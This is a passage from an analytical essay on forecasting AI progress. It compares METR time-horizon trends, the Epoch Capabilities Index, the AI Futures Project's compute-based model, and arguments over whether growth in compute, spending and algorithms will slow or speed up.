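Other forecasters skip the inputs and extend a measure of what AI systems can do. The most widely used is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is much shorter. If k is 0.8, for example, it is about 18% of h.

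*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR had earlier reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, 60 minutes would have grown to 146 in nine months, less than half the measured value. METR later corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the forecast would still have been far too low.

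In the January table the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The two rates lead to very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to get from 320 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2.9 years |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

The faster rate uses more recent data, but only about two years of it, and a few unusually good models can make a short record look like a new trend. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months, between the two estimates.

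These forecasts have also become harder to check. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. A forecaster can still extend the trend line to tasks that take a month, but nobody will be able to tell whether the horizon still follows the trend until METR has enough longer tasks.

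Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days for the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It projected that they would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, which requires a nearly 400-fold increase in task length. The author had little confidence in the extrapolation, because growth in computation would probably slow towards the end of the period, but task length might by then be growing faster than exponentially.

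The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that the horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially. In a simple version of the argument, performance rises in a straight line with the time spent on a task:

human performance = h₀ + h × time

AI performance = a₀ + a × time

The AI system does better at first (a₀ is larger than h₀) but gains less from each extra hour (a is smaller than h). People overtake it after (a₀ − h₀)/(h − a) hours, which is its time horizon. Suppose the AI system's head start is 10 points and people gain 1 point an hour. If the AI system gains 0.5 points an hour, its horizon is 20 hours. At 0.75 it is 40 hours, at 0.875 it is 80, and at 1 people never catch up. If a starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.25 a year, the horizon doubles in the first year, doubles again in the next half year, and becomes infinite at the end of the second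 year.

The mathematics is right, but it assumes that a keeps rising until it equals h. For that to happen, AI systems must come to use extra time as well as people do, and the model includes no mechanism for this. If a stalled at 0.9, the horizon would stop growing at 100 hours.

### A capabilities index that sped up

METR's measurements mostly cover software, but the Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. It combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method developed by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it.

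GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. Adding 8 points a year gives 154 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. That forecast would have been 13 points too low, which is most of a year's progress at the newer rate. The index has no natural unit, so the error doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra was 8% more capable than expected.

Progress on both measures sped up at about the time developers began training reasoning models. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a bend in the time-horizon trend, but too small a change to count as the new approach that Yudkowsky expected. A forecaster who assumed in 2023 that some unnamed method would keep AI improving at the same rate would have been right about the improvement but wrong about the rate. Neither trend supports the sceptics' expectation of a slowdown.

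In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the author says he had expected progress in 2026 to be somewhat slower than in 2025 but now expects it to be a good deal faster, partly because AI systems have become more useful for AI research.

### Time or inputs?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that accounts for the inputs. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI system that could replace a company's whole programming staff. It then projects effective compute from the growth of computation, human research and AI research.

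In the model, research effort produces better algorithms much as it produces better chips in Bloom and colleagues' equation, with each gain making the next one harder. The model can therefore leave future discoveries unspecified, but it assumes that research will keep producing them for a predictable amount of effort. This form of the strong claim is more defensible because the model forecasts less progress if research effort stops growing.

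Two of the forecasters behind the model adjusted its results in ways that show how they treat unknowns. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model and thought it had improved his forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo was unimpressed by arguments that current methods have fundamental limits, because he saw the past decade as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". But he took two limits seriously: the inability of AI systems to keep learning after training and their need for far more data than people need.

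Some readers objected to replacing the straight line with a model of inputs. One commenter thought that a straight line over time would forecast the horizon better until investment stopped or AI greatly sped up research. To support this, the commenter had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plot Moore's law against several measures:

- It fitted poorly against the chip industry's yearly revenue and investment.
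- It fitted much better against the total investment made so far.
- It fitted slightly better still against the calendar year.

The commenter concluded that trying to predict progress in chips from investment in 1990 would have gone badly. The commenter's plots were informal, lacked the data checks of a published study, and stopped at about 2010. The commenter thought total investment would predict progress better after then, but only because firms had invested less once Moore's law was failing. The commenter also conceded that the time horizon might resemble clock speed more than transistor counts.

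Another participant replied that if a large change in investment would break the trend, a moderate one should at least alter it. The same person was surprised that each doubling of total investment seemed to bring more doublings of performance as time went on, not fewer as one would expect. Arithmetic may explain part of this. Even if yearly investment grows at a constant rate, the running total doubles quickly at first, because it starts near zero, and then more slowly. If performance doubles every two years throughout, it will double more times during each later doubling of total investment, because those take longer.

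A third commenter thought the comparison was mistaken. Chipmakers learn from experience as they produce more chips, whereas an AI model's abilities depend on how much computation and data developers use to train it. On this view, effective compute is the natural variable to plot the horizon against, even if calendar time gives a neater line.

A slightly better fit before 2010 can't settle the dispute, because the two methods give different forecasts only when the inputs depart from their trend. Nagy and colleagues could hardly distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law for the same reason. A straight line is therefore reasonable for a forecast of a year or two, when budgets and chip orders are largely known. Extending it to 2035 means assuming that spending will keep growing at the same pace or that something else will make up the difference.

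### Reasons to expect slower growth in inputs

A trend in AI inputs has already broken once. In 2018 OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later concluded that this estimate was too high and found evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. After five years, a forecast using OpenAI's rate would be about 65 times higher than one using the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has since reported for leading language models.

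Limits on spending make another break in the trend likely. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year and computation per dollar only 1.5-fold, the remaining factor of about 2.4 has to come from larger budgets and longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer for many years, because developers would finish them with outdated chips and methods. If larger budgets had to supply the whole factor, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $80 billion in five years, and to $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in six and a half. Ryan Carey made a similar calculation in 2018 and, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, expected spending growth to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

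The philosopher Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, partly because he thinks developers can no longer cheaply scale up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. In October 2025 he estimated that developers had increased the computation used for this about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another million-fold increase would raise the total cost about a million-fold, which nobody could afford. The earlier increase was a one-time gain, like filling the empty space on Moore's chips.

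Ord also argues that some of the recent gains come from letting models do more computation on each problem. Users pay for that computation on every task, and for some models the cost per hour of work is approaching a human wage. One commenter on the AI Futures Model concluded that an automated coder might exist several years before it was cheap enough to use.

Lifland replied that extra computation at the time of use could explain only a small part of the progress. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levelled off at a horizon of about ten minutes however much text it was allowed to produce, while GPT-5 reached more than two hours. Abilities that are expensive at first have also tended to become cheap quickly. This is good evidence that the models themselves improved. But it doesn't answer Ord's point about reinforcement learning, because that training may be one reason they improved and could still get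 too expensive.

The slowdown hasn't appeared in the capabilities index yet. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the index had grown about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. Ord's forecast is for 2027 and later, so these figures don't count against it yet.

### AI systems that do research

If spending slows, AI systems that do AI research could compensate. Unlike most future mechanisms, this one is already known and partly in use. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to progress, since a lot of the code may be routine or work that nobody would have done otherwise. In December 2025 Lifland estimated that AI was speeding up software research at leading companies by only about 10%.

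AI help is also unlikely to explain the 2024 acceleration. One commenter on the AI Futures Model pointed out that the capabilities index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI systems were good enough at programming to help researchers much.

The AI Futures Model gives a condition for this kind of progress to sustain itself. Let S be the efficiency of AI software. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to Sᵐ as better AI systems choose better experiments, while further progress gets harder in proportion to S^β. If the amount of computation is fixed, then

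growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If m is smaller, each takes longer. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

| m | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | growth slows down |
| 1.0 | the same | exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | growth runs away within 8 years unless it meets a limit |

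A small difference in m therefore determines whether growth slows or explodes, and nobody has measured m well. The model's estimates of "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, rest partly on a survey of 12 people. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 38% chance that improvements in taste alone would make growth speed up.

Experiments also need computation. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. The model accounts for this, but its figures come from asking how much human researchers would gain from more computation or more programmers, and AI researchers might find ways to run experiments with less computation. So far, knowing the mechanism in advance has helped little in predicting the rate of progress, much as with extreme ultraviolet lithography.

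### Effective compute after five years

The table shows how much these disagreements matter, using the growth rates that Astral Codex Ten reports, 3.6-fold a year for physical computation and 3.0-fold for algorithms. Each cell gives the total growth in effective compute over five years. "Halves" means that the doubling time becomes twice as long.

| | Algorithms: rate persists | Algorithms: rate halves | Algorithms: progress stops |
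|---|---|---|---|
| Computation: rate persists | 147,000-fold | 9,400-fold | 605-fold |
| Computation: rate halves | 6,000-fold | 380-fold | 25-fold |
| Computation: growth stops | 243-fold | 16-fold | none |

If both rates halve, developers have 380 times as much effective compute after five years. The weak claim is then correct, but a forecast based on the strong claim is too high by a factor of more than 380. The error in dates is smaller, because developers take five years to reach the level forecast for two and a half.

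The row in which computation stops growing is more extreme than it may look, because it requires both that budgets stop rising and that chips stop improving. If training budgets and run lengths stayed the same but computation per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, physical computation would still rise about 7.6-fold. If algorithms also kept improving at their old rate, effective compute would rise about 1,800-fold.

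That figure is probably too high, though, because the two rates are connected. Most of the algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured depended on training ever larger models. If budgets level off, developers would also have fewer chips than planned for the experiments that lead to new algorithms. A forecaster who expects this should therefore lower the algorithmic rate as well, unless there is evidence that researchers can sustain it with the computation they already have.
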